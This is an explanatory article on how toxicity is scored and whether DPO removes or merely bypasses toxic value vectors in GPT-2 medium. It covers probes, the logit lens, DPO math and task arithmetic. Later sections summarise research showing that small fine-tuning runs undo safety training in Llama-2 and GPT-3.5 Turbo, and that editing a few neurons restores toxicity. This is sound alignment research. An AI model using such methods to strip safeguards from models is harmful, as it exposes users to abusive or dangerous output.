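# Toxic regions in language-model parameters, and whether preference fine-tuning removes or bypasses them

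## What toxicity, toxic weights and preference fine-tuning are

Language models learn to produce insults, slurs and threats from the web text in their training data. A later round of training, called fine-tuning, can stop most of this toxic output. The fine-tuned model may have lost the ability to produce toxic text, or the ability may remain unused in its weights.

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further or edit them by hand, so an ability that the model has but doesn't use might be restored with little effort. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, concluded that preference fine-tuning leaves the ability to produce toxic text unused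 but still present in one small model, GPT-2 medium. Later work has corrected part of their explanation. All of these studies depend on measuring toxicity, which has problems of its own.

### Toxicity and how researchers score it

Toxicity here means insulting, hateful, obscene or threatening language, as a classifier scores it. For example, a model produces toxic output if it completes "You are such a piece of" with a swear word. Harmful compliance means carrying out a request that a safety-trained model should refuse, whether or not the wording is toxic. If a model writes a polite phishing e-mail, that is harmful compliance, but a toxicity classifier would probably not flag it. A model that writes dialogue for a novelist's foul-mouthed character produces toxic language, but it has done nothing it should have refused.

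Researchers often conflate toxicity with safety. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the most popular toxicity scorer. Some of them used toxicity scores to answer questions about model safety without mentioning the mismatch.

The scorer is Perspective API, a free web service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It takes a short text and returns a number between 0 and 1. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive other people out of the conversation.

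The usual test prompts come from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective scale, and cut each sentence in half. A model receives the first half and writes a continuation, which Perspective scores. A score above 0.5 counts as toxic. With 25 tries per prompt, the smallest GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the harmless ones.

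Lee and colleagues, like several groups after them, use only a "challenge" subset of 1,199 prompts. Gehman and colleagues originally counted 1,225 such prompts, each of which drew at least one continuation scoring 0.9 from each of five models that had not been detoxified. The public file has 99,442 prompts instead of 100,000, according to TensorFlow's *real toxicity prompts* page, which may account for the difference. Many of the challenge prompts are already toxic, while others look innocent but end on an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of". A score on this subset therefore reflects a model's worst behavior and is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

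Some studies use a different scorer. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) uses Detoxify, an open-source classifier that the company Unitary trained on comments from three public Jigsaw competitions. The two scales are not interchangeable, so scores can be safely compared only within a study. On the challenge prompts, GPT-2 medium before any fine-tuning has an average score of 0.453 in Lee and colleagues' experiments, which used Perspective, and 0.545 in Yang and colleagues' experiments, which used Detoxify.

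RealToxicityPrompts tested Perspective's toxicity scores by having three of the paper's researchers judge 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the documents but only 80% of the outputs, and the correlation dropped from 0.83 to 0.65. Perspective was therefore less reliable on machine-written text, which is what these studies use it to score.

The errors are also systematic. Hartmann and colleagues collect evidence that Perspective over-flags African-American English, reclaimed slurs and plain statements such as "I am a gay man", and that it misses implicit hate, which a reader recognises only with background knowledge. In one test it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Detoxify is also overly sensitive to vocabulary. According to the model card for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, a comment containing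 swearing will probably count as toxic whatever its author's tone or intent. Its developers also say, in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, that their models are likely to fail on unfamiliar kinds of toxic language. If a language model replaced swearing with cold contempt, either scorer could rate its output as non-toxic.

Researchers also disagree about what the score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as a probability of toxicity, because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against an artificial set in which half the comments were toxic, so that 0.6 does not correspond to how common toxicity is, how severe it is, or how many readers would object. This probably matters little for a before-and-after comparison that uses a single scorer.

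Jigsaw's silent retraining of Perspective matters more because it can change the scores of identical texts. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the RealToxicityPrompts texts with Perspective in February 2023 and found that the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. Rescoring the outputs of 37 models in a public benchmark moved one OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd. Nobody will be able to repeat this check after December 31, 2026, the date Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets for ending the service. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million text snippets, which preserve a baseline but can't be used to score a new model's output.

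### What a layer adds

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers and keeps a vector of 1,024 numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer has two parts that read this vector in turn and add their outputs to it. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The second, a feed-forward block called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the resulting vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher dot products get higher probabilities.

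The MLP is where researchers have looked hardest for toxicity, because its output splits neatly into pieces. Each MLP in GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual stream as it enters the block, the output (leaving out constant terms) is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{4096} m_i\,\mathbf{v}_i, \qquad m_i = \mathrm{GELU}(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i).$$

Training fixes two vectors for each neuron, a key vector $\mathbf{k}_i$ and a value vector $\mathbf{v}_i$. The dot product $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i$ is large when the residual stream points in a similar direction to the key. The GELU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative ones to just below zero. For example, 3 stays at about 3.0 and −1 becomes −0.16. Applying GELU to the dot product gives the neuron's activation, $m_i$, which sets how much of $\mathbf{v}_i$ the neuron adds.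 The input text changes the size of this contribution, and its sign if the activation is slightly negative, but the contribution is always a multiple of $\mathbf{v}_i$.

Newer models such as Llama, Gemma and Mistral compute the activation with an extra gate. Yang and colleagues point out that the output is still a sum of value vectors, each with its own multiplier, so the same analysis applies.

A neuron's activation region is the set of residual-stream states that make it fire, meaning $m_i$ is above zero. For a GPT-2 neuron, this is every state on one side of a flat boundary. Lee and colleagues mean regions of this kind when they write of regions that elicit toxicity.

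Suppose a neuron's value vector pushes the output towards swear words. Training could stop this in several ways. It could change the value vector so that the neuron pushes the output elsewhere. It could rotate the key vector so that the neuron fires on different text. Or it could leave the neuron unchanged and adjust earlier layers so that the residual stream no longer activates it. These changes might all produce the same polite output, so one can tell them apart only by examining the weights and activations.

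### Probes, the logit lens and activation patching

To find such neurons, researchers first need a direction in the residual stream that stands for toxicity. A linear probe supplies one. Lee and colleagues ran 561,808 Jigsaw comments, each with a human label of toxic or non-toxic, through GPT-2 medium, averaged the final-layer residual stream over the tokens of each comment, and trained a simple classifier on the averages. In the form that Yang and colleagues use, the classifier is

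$$P(\text{toxic}\mid\bar{\mathbf{x}}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{x}} + b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe of Lee and colleagues labelled 94% of the held-out comments correctly. Its weights $\mathbf{w}$ form a vector of the same length as the residual stream, so one can compare them with every value vector in the model by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A value vector that points in nearly the same direction as the probe is a toxic vector, and its neuron is a toxic neuron. "Nearly" has no natural cut-off here: Lee and colleagues took the closest 128 vectors and Yang and colleagues the closest 256.

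An accurate probe shows that a simple classifier can extract the information, but not that the model relies on the probe's direction when it writes. To test this, both groups subtracted a multiple of the probe vector from the residual stream during generation and found that toxicity scores fell. A weakness of this evidence is that the probes and the Detoxify scorer were both trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments, so some of their agreement comes from the shared training data. Hartmann and colleagues make a similar complaint about the wider field, where one company's notion of toxicity has often determined both the training labels and the evaluation scores.

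We can also interpret a value vector by how it changes the model's token predictions. Let $\mathbf{e}_w$ be the model's stored vector for token $w$. If we ignore what later layers do, adding $m_i\mathbf{v}_i$ to the residual stream multiplies that token's weight in the final prediction by $\exp(m_i\,\mathbf{e}_w\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)$. The model then rescales the weights of all tokens into probabilities that sum to one. For example, if $\mathbf{e}_w\cdot\mathbf{v}_i$ is 0.5, an activation of 2 multiplies the token's weight by $e^{1}$, or about 2.7, while an activation of 0.1 increases it by about 5%.

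Ranking all tokens by the dot product gives a list of the tokens the neuron promotes. For neuron 770 in layer 19 of GPT-2 medium, the list consists of swear words along with "garbage" and "trash". For neuron 771 in layer 12, it is "delusional, hypocritical, arrogant, nonsense". Lists like these led earlier researchers to think that value vectors carry recognisable concepts. The logit lens applies the same method to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, showing which token the model would predict if the remaining layers were missing. The token lists can be messy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the top tokens of the toxicity probe include "en", "kommen" and "iyah" among the obscenities.

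Activation patching measures how much a neuron contributes to the text a model generates, which neither a probe nor a token list does. The researcher copies the activations of chosen neurons from one model into another, or from one run of a model into another run, lets everything else run as normal, and sees how the output changes. Yang and colleagues took a model from before fine-tuning and set selected neurons to their average activations in the fine-tuned model, averaged over the 1,199 challenge prompts and 20 generated tokens for each.

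In an invented example, the original model scores 0.50 for toxicity, the fine-tuned model 0.20, and the patched model 0.44. The patch reproduces 0.06 of the 0.30 drop, so the patched neurons account for 20% of the effect. The method is somewhat imprecise because averaging removes differences in a neuron's behavior between prompts, but it measures an effect that would otherwise be inferred from similarity between vectors.

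### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to change a model's behaviour. Developers collect prompts with the answers they want and train the model to make those answers more probable by minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. The training data doesn't include bad answers, so these become less probable only because the good answers become more probable.

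Gehman and colleagues tried a closely related method in 2020, further training a model on web documents that Perspective had scored as non-toxic. The share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 88% to 59%. This was among the best results of the methods they tested, but they still asked whether a model can ever fully "forget" the toxic text it was first trained on.

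Preference fine-tuning uses pairs. For each prompt there is a preferred answer $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model on such pairs and then train the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start. The KL term measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to drop the reward model. The best possible solution to the problem above has a known form,

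$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

with $Z(x)$ there only to make the probabilities sum to one. One can rearrange this to express the reward through the model's own probabilities. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO, which training averages over all pairs:

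$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right).$$

For example, a pair might have the prompt "Holy", the preferred answer "cow" and a swear word as the rejected answer. The reference model might give "cow" a probability of 0.10 and the swear word 0.40. The trained model starts out identical to the reference, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$.

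Some steps later, the probability of "cow" is 0.20 and that of the swear word is 0.10. The ratios are now 2 and 0.25, their logarithms are 0.693 and −1.386, and the difference between the logarithms is 2.079. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Lee and colleagues used, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is 0.208 and the loss is 0.595. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is weighted more heavily the worse the model still ranks the pair. That weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.448, so training continues to move the two probabilities apart. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model's language can degenerate.

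With $\beta = 1$, the same shift in probabilities would have reduced the loss to 0.118 and the strength of the push to 0.111. The push would have almost stopped, even though the swear word would still have a one in ten chance. A higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it began. The loss needs no separate penalty for this because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the KL constraint enters through the reference model's place in the formula.

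The formula for $\pi^*$ implies that the ideal DPO model can still write everything the reference model could, even if less often, because it multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a positive number. In the example, the reference odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the swear word. If "cow" earns 0.3 more reward, the odds fall by a factor of $e^{3}$, to about 0.2 to 1, when $\beta = 0.1$, but only to about 3 to 1 when $\beta = 1$. No finite difference in reward reduces them to zero. In the experiment of Lee and colleagues, the reference model was the original GPT-2 medium, which can produce toxic text.

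The reference model constrains probabilities, but the loss contains no term for the distance between old and new weights. Lee and colleagues conjecture that the KL constraint explains why the weights in their experiment hardly changed. That is plausible, but they also trained with a learning rate of one millionth and stopped after roughly 6,000 pairs, and either choice could have kept the changes small.

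The constraint is also looser than it sounds. When the data always prefer the same answer, the loss keeps shrinking as the gap widens, however far the model has drifted. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds between the two answers must shift by a factor of about 3.5 billion before the strength of the push drops to 0.1, though over a 20-token continuation this is a factor of three per token.

### Suppression, bypass and removal

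Suppression is any change that lowers toxic output while the weights able to produce it remain. A crude example is the word filter that Gehman and colleagues put on GPT-2, which set the probability of every word on a list of profanities to zero. It altered no weights at all. (It also worked badly: the share of toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation went from 88% to 81%.)

Bypass is a kind of suppression in which the residual stream shifts so that toxic neurons fire less. A word filter is not a bypass, because the neurons fire as before and the filter discards the result.

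A behaviour has been removed only if restoring it takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it.

A lower toxicity score is consistent with any of these, so it can't distinguish between them. If fine-tuning bypasses the toxic value vectors, they should look the same before and after it, but their neurons should activate less on the same prompts. Making those neurons fire again should also bring the toxicity back. Lee and colleagues reported all three results in GPT-2 medium, where they made toxic neurons fire again by enlarging their key vectors. These results don't establish how much of the improvement the bypass explains, because fine-tuning may have changed other neurons too. Activation patching can help estimate the bypass's share.

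Showing that a model's toxic ability has been removed requires a relearning test. The researcher briefly trains the supposedly clean model on toxic text and counts how many examples it needs to return to its old toxicity scores, then counts how many a control model that never had the behaviour needs to reach the same scores. If the treated model needs 50 examples and the control needs 5,000, most of the ability was still there. Inspecting the weights can't replace this test, because an edit may erase every toxic vector on a list of 128 and miss others that have the same effect.

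The control would be difficult to build because it requires pretraining on text without toxicity, which is hard to find. Gehman and colleagues estimated that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus were toxic by Perspective's standard, as were 2.1% in an open replica of the corpus. Filtering with Perspective would miss much of the implicit hate and remove harmless text in African-American English, so even a carefully built control would only approximate a model that had never been trained on toxic language.

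## Toxic output traced to weights, and safety training undone (2020 to 2023)

Lee and colleagues' 2024 study combined two lines of research. In one, researchers tried to work out which weights produce which text, and used what they learned to make GPT-2 less toxic. In the other, researchers studied how easily further training restores a behaviour that fine-tuning seems to have removed.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

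Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, but early research on how transformers work concentrated on attention. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed that each neuron in these layers works like a memory entry, with a key that detects a pattern in the text so far and a value that raises the probability of tokens that tend to follow it.

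They tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. From its 65,536 neurons they sampled 160, ten per layer, and searched the training data for the 25 sentence openings that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. They found at least one for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial, such as ending in the word "substitutes", while those in the upper layers had more to do with meaning. For example, one neuron in the top layer responded to text about television shows.

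The evidence about value vectors is weaker. For each neuron, Geva and colleagues took the sentence opening that activated it most and checked whether the next word was the token its value vector promotes most. This almost never happened in the lower ten layers. The match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, which is still low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

Their results also suggest caution about attributing a behaviour to a single neuron. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the token a layer promoted most was not the top token of any of its neurons.

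*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) looked at the value vectors on their own. Annotators read the top 30 tokens for each of 120 vectors from the smallest GPT-2 and looked for themes that at least four tokens shared. One vector promoted "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers". The themes covered 37% of the tokens, compared with 16% for random vectors. Most of the tokens therefore fitted no theme that an annotator could name, but the paper argues that 37% is an underestimate because people find it hard to spot themes in isolated tokens and fragments of words.

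The same paper tested whether feed-forward layers choose a token mainly by raising its score or by lowering the scores of competing tokens. In GPT-2 medium, the ten most influential neurons in a layer strongly raised the scores of tokens that rose to first place and stayed there. When a leading token lost its place, their average effect on its score was close to zero, so other tokens had apparently overtaken it without the layer lowering its score.

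### Turning up the polite neurons

If layers work by promoting words, one could reduce toxicity by strengthening neurons that promote harmless words, without finding the toxic ones. Geva and colleagues spent less than five minutes choosing ten value vectors with top tokens such as "peaceful, stable, healthy, calm" or variations on "thanks". They fixed the activations of these ten neurons at 3, whatever the input. At that activation, a single neuron multiplies a token's weight by about 4.5 if the token's embedding has a dot product of 0.5 with the neuron's value vector.

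The ten vectors come from layers 14 to 23, so they can't be from the smallest GPT-2, which has only 12 layers. The layer numbers are consistent with GPT-2 medium, which Lee and colleagues later studied.

The test used the challenge subset of RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scored the outputs. The table also gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Self-debiasing is an earlier method that encourages the model to be toxic, identifies which tokens become more likely, and makes those tokens less likely in the real output.

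| Method | Toxic completions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten hand-picked neurons turned up | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten random neurons with non-toxic top tokens turned up | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Word filter | 46.9% | not given |

Adjusting ten neurons, about 0.01% of the total, cut toxic completions by almost half, while adjusting neurons that were merely non-toxic had little effect. Threats fell proportionally more (from 16.4% to 6.0%) than profanity (from 52.5% to 27.9%). Perplexity rose, probably because the adjustment pushed every sentence towards words like "thanks", whether or not they fit.

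The method was designed to suppress toxicity rather than remove it. According to the paper's ethics statement, it changes only how strongly information in the model shows up in its predictions, not the information itself. No longer fixing the ten activations restores the original model.

The experiment also can't show where toxicity comes from. The polite neurons may have outweighed toxic neurons that were still firing, or they may have shifted the residual stream so that toxic neurons in later layers fired less, which would be a bypass.

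Researchers still use this way of reading feed-forward layers. The usual alternative is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break a model's activations into readable features. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that reading the feed-forward layers directly works almost as well.

### Subtracting toxic training from the weights

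Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, edited the weights themselves. They first made GPT-2 much more toxic on purpose, by training it on online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8, and recorded how far each weight moved. They call the result a task vector:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ stands for all the weights before this training and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ for all the weights after it. They then moved the original model in the opposite direction:

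$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} - \lambda\tau.$$

Suppose the toxic training moved one weight from 0.50 to 0.54. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the edited weight is 0.48. They tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 and kept the largest one that left perplexity within 0.5 points of the original model's.

To measure the effect, they generated 1,000 continuations of the phrase "I don't care if this is controversial" and scored them with Detoxify. In GPT-2 Large, the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity rose from 16.4 to 16.9. Ordinary fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did worse on both measures, at 1.8% and 17.2. A random change of the same size had no effect, so the direction of the edit matters. They also trained a model directly to make toxic comments less probable. It produced no toxic text, but it could no longer write at all, with a perplexity above ten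 billion.

The edit was less effective in smaller models. Toxic continuations fell from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small. The drop in GPT-2 Small, from 37 toxic outputs to 25 in 1,000 samples, could easily be chance.

These figures all come from a single mild prompt. The edit also reduced toxicity on the challenge prompts, but Ilharco and colleagues acknowledge that much of it remained. Their experiments on image classifiers suggest that, more generally, subtraction works less well when a model already shows the unwanted behaviour strongly. They speculate that extra training then strengthens the behaviour only slightly, so the task vector gives a less clear direction to move away from.

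They call this "forgetting", but they measured toxicity only in what the model writes immediately after the edit and didn't test whether further training brings it back. The edit also changes weights throughout the network, so its success doesn't show that toxicity is stored in any particular place. Model-editing research still uses subtraction as a benchmark. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) tests it on image and text models, and measures success by how far accuracy on the target task falls while the model keeps at least 95% of its performance on other tasks.

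### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, asked whether fine-tuning deletes abilities. They used small models and artificial tasks, so they knew exactly what each model had learned and could build a control model that had never had the ability. Such a control is hard to build for toxicity.

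In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a small transformer to count how often a letter, usually *a*, appears in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some versions, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get every answer right by counting *a* as before and adding one. The fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$, where $f$ is the old ability and $g$ is a small extra step that they call a wrapper.

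Deleting between 5 and 15 neurons made the model count *a* well again and *b* worse, even though its earlier answers suggested that it had lost the ability to count *a*. A linear probe could also still read the number of *a*s from the model's intermediate layers.

These results were clearest when fine-tuning used a learning rate one-hundredth of the pretraining rate. At one-tenth, the probes became less accurate when the model had hardly practised counting *b* before, so larger updates did damage the old ability.

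They also fine-tuned the models a second time, back towards the original task of counting *a*. When pretraining had included plenty of practice with *b*, the ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. With very little practice, it took about 3,000 steps. A control model that had first learned to count *b* needed about 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*, and managed it only at the higher learning rate. In the least favourable case, the hidden ability therefore reduced the training needed by only about a third.

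In a further experiment, Jain and colleagues took models trained to write simple children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Many of the fine-tuned models still wrote twists in 31% to 69% of their stories, so it isn't surprising that they relearned twists quickly. The fairest comparison uses the method that brought twists down to 12%, the same rate as in a control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining.

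| Share of stories with a twist, by training steps | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained out, first learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists trained out, second learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control with no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

This relearning test had a proper control, and the treated models recovered faster. One reached 81% in 300 steps, while the control took up to 3,000. The numbers are rough, however. Nearly all the percentages in the original results are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about 16 stories.

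Jain and colleagues conclude that developers could accidentally remove a model's "safety wrapper" by fine-tuning it on an unrelated task. They extrapolate this from experiments on letter counting and plot twists, which involved no toxic text, refusals or preference training.

### Safety training undone in chat models

Two papers from October 2023 had already shown that safety training in real chat models was easy to undo. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, studied Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Meta and OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests. They gave the models 330 such requests and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. A small amount of training on harmful examples raised the share of answers with the worst rating from under 2% to around 90% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to about 80% for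 Llama-2.

Harmless training data also weakened the safety training, though by less. One pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the share of worst-rated answers from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding examples of refusals to the Alpaca data lowered the GPT-3.5 Turbo figure to about 20%.

Qi and colleagues infer that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". Part of this is hard to dispute, because a handful of examples can't have taught the models how to answer hundreds of unrelated requests. Most of that knowledge must have survived the safety training. It is less clear that the refusals were unusually shallow, since other habits learned in fine-tuning might be just as easy to overwrite. The result with harmless data could mean that the models forgot their safety training,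 or that they learned from Alpaca to be helpful in a way that conflicts with refusing.

These results are about harmful compliance, and a side experiment in the paper shows how much this differs from toxicity. Qi and colleagues ran several automatic filters on 100 harmful answers from their training data, counting any score of at least 0.7 as a flag. Perspective flagged 17 answers and Detoxify flagged 27, while GPT-4 gave all 100 its worst rating.

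In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested eight open chat models from five organisations on questions they should refuse. Before further training, the models gave improper answers to between 0% and 25.5% of the questions. After a small amount of training on harmful examples, the range was 98% to 99.5%, even though the test questions came from categories that the training data left out. Average scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. Two of the models also began answering harmful questions in Chinese and French, although the training examples were all in English.

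On prompts designed to draw out hateful text about different groups of people, toxicity also rose in all five models tested, and it increased thirtyfold in Llama-2-13B-Chat. The starting level was probably very low, so the multiple may exaggerate the change. Hate speech was one of the categories missing from the new training data, so the models were likely drawing on something learned in pretraining.

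Neither paper examined what safety training had changed inside the models. Jain and colleagues had studied the internal changes caused by fine-tuning, but only on toy tasks. Geva and colleagues had shown how to read individual value vectors in models without safety training. To connect these results, someone would have to find the weights that promote toxic text in a real language model, train the model on human preferences, and compare those weights and their activations before and after training.

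## DPO leaves GPT-2's toxic vectors in place (January 2024)

In January 2024, Lee and colleagues located value vectors in GPT-2 medium that promote toxic text. They trained the model with DPO until it wrote much less toxic text, then compared its weights before and after and found that none had changed much. They then brought the toxicity back by editing seven neurons. A conference version of the paper later that year added Llama-2-7B, a larger model from Meta.

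### Finding the toxic vectors

Lee and colleagues searched for toxic vectors using the toxicity probe they had trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments. They kept the 128 of GPT-2 medium's 98,304 value vectors that had the highest cosine similarity to the probe. Other cut-offs gave similar results.

Most of the paper's token lists are plainly abusive. For example, neuron 2669 in layer 18 promotes "whining, idiots, stupid, smug". Others are less clear. Neuron 255 in layer 16 promotes "disgrace, shameful, coward, unacceptable", most of which could appear in a polite letter of complaint.

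The comparison also assumes that a direction means the same thing throughout the model. The probe comes from the last layer, while the seven vectors with printed token lists come from layers 12 to 19. The assumption is reasonable because every layer adds to the same residual stream. However, later layers also process a neuron's output, so its final effect can differ from its token list.

To see what the 128 vectors have in common, Lee and colleagues applied singular value decomposition (SVD), which summarises a set of vectors by a few directions at right angles to each other. The leading direction is the unit vector with the largest total squared dot product with the set:

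$$\mathbf{u}_0 = \arg\max_{\|\mathbf{u}\|=1}\ \sum_{i=1}^{128}(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{u})^2.$$

Each later direction does the same for whatever the earlier ones leave unexplained. The top tokens of $\mathbf{u}_0$ are mostly swear words, plus "losers". The next two directions promote mainly sexual words, and one of them heavily favours words for women and their bodies, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the dataset and the model. The lists include "nude" and "intercourse", which a health leaflet might use, so the probe is probably partly detecting subject matter rather than abuse.

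They then tested whether these directions affect the output by subtracting a fixed multiple of one vector from the last layer's residual stream during generation. They chose the multiple so that perplexity rose about as much as it later did under DPO, from 21.7 to between 23.3 and 23.6. Average toxicity on the challenge prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.245 with the probe vector, 0.268 with $\mathbf{u}_0$, and 0.305 with the value vector of neuron 770 in layer 19.

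This is good evidence that the vectors point towards toxic words, but weaker evidence that the neurons cause toxic output in the unmodified model. The subtraction happens at the last layer, where little remains except turning the residual stream into token probabilities, so it works much like a soft word filter. If a swear word's stored vector has a dot product of 0.5 with the value vector, subtracting four times the value vector multiplies the word's weight by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, whether or not the neuron fired. Lee and colleagues also don't report a comparison with a random vector scaled to raise perplexity by the same amount.

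### Training on machine-made pairs

Lee and colleagues automatically generated 24,576 preference pairs, using sentences from Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as prompts. GPT-2 produced the preferred continuation by picking its most probable token at every step. For the rejected one, they used PPLM ("plug and play language models"), a method that steers a model while it writes. Before the model chooses each token, PPLM computes how the model's activations would have to change for a classifier to rate the text as more toxic, and moves them a little way in that direction. Lee and colleagues used their toxicity probe as the classifier.

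The choice of toxic vectors and the content of the rejected text therefore both depended on the same probe. Training penalised the kind of text GPT-2 writes when its activations are shifted towards what the probe classifies as toxic. DPO might act less on these neurons if the rejected answers were insults written by people.

The preferred answers were also unusually easy for GPT-2 to learn, since it would have written them anyway. It mainly had to learn to produce toxic text less often, which may have helped keep the weight changes small.

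Training stopped once the loss on held-out pairs had not improved for ten checks. That took about 6,000 pairs in the January version and 6,700 in the conference version, or roughly 1,500 to 1,700 updates of four pairs each. Toxicity fell to 0.208, while perplexity rose to 23.34. Lee and colleagues also had the model continue 2,000 Wikipedia sentences and measured how many words its continuations shared with the real ones. This score hardly changed, going from 0.193 before training to 0.195 after. The perplexity and word-overlap tests both use Wikipedia text, as did the training prompts, so they could miss damage to other kinds of writing.

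Swear words are still likely next tokens after DPO. GPT-2's most probable next token after "You are such a piece of" was originally a swear word. After DPO, that word ranked third, behind "work" and "art". After "Holy", the same word fell from first to fourth, behind "cow", "crap" and "Grail".

Lee and colleagues used the logit lens to see where in the network this change happens. For 295 prompts that GPT-2 had continued with that swear word, they tracked the word's probability from layer to layer. In the original model, the largest increases all came from MLP blocks. After DPO, the same blocks raised the probability far less.

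### Small weight changes and less active neurons

Lee and colleagues found that every parameter, including the toxic keys and values, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. On average, the norm difference was below 0.00001, except in the layer that converts the residual stream into token scores, where it was below 0.001.

Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99 differ in angle by 8 degrees, a shift of 14% of their length, so the cosine figure allows more change than it seems to. The norm figure is far stricter, but Lee and colleagues don't say whether they measured the norm of the difference between the vectors or only compared the vectors' lengths. Either way, a value vector that has turned by at most 8 degrees will still promote mostly the same words.

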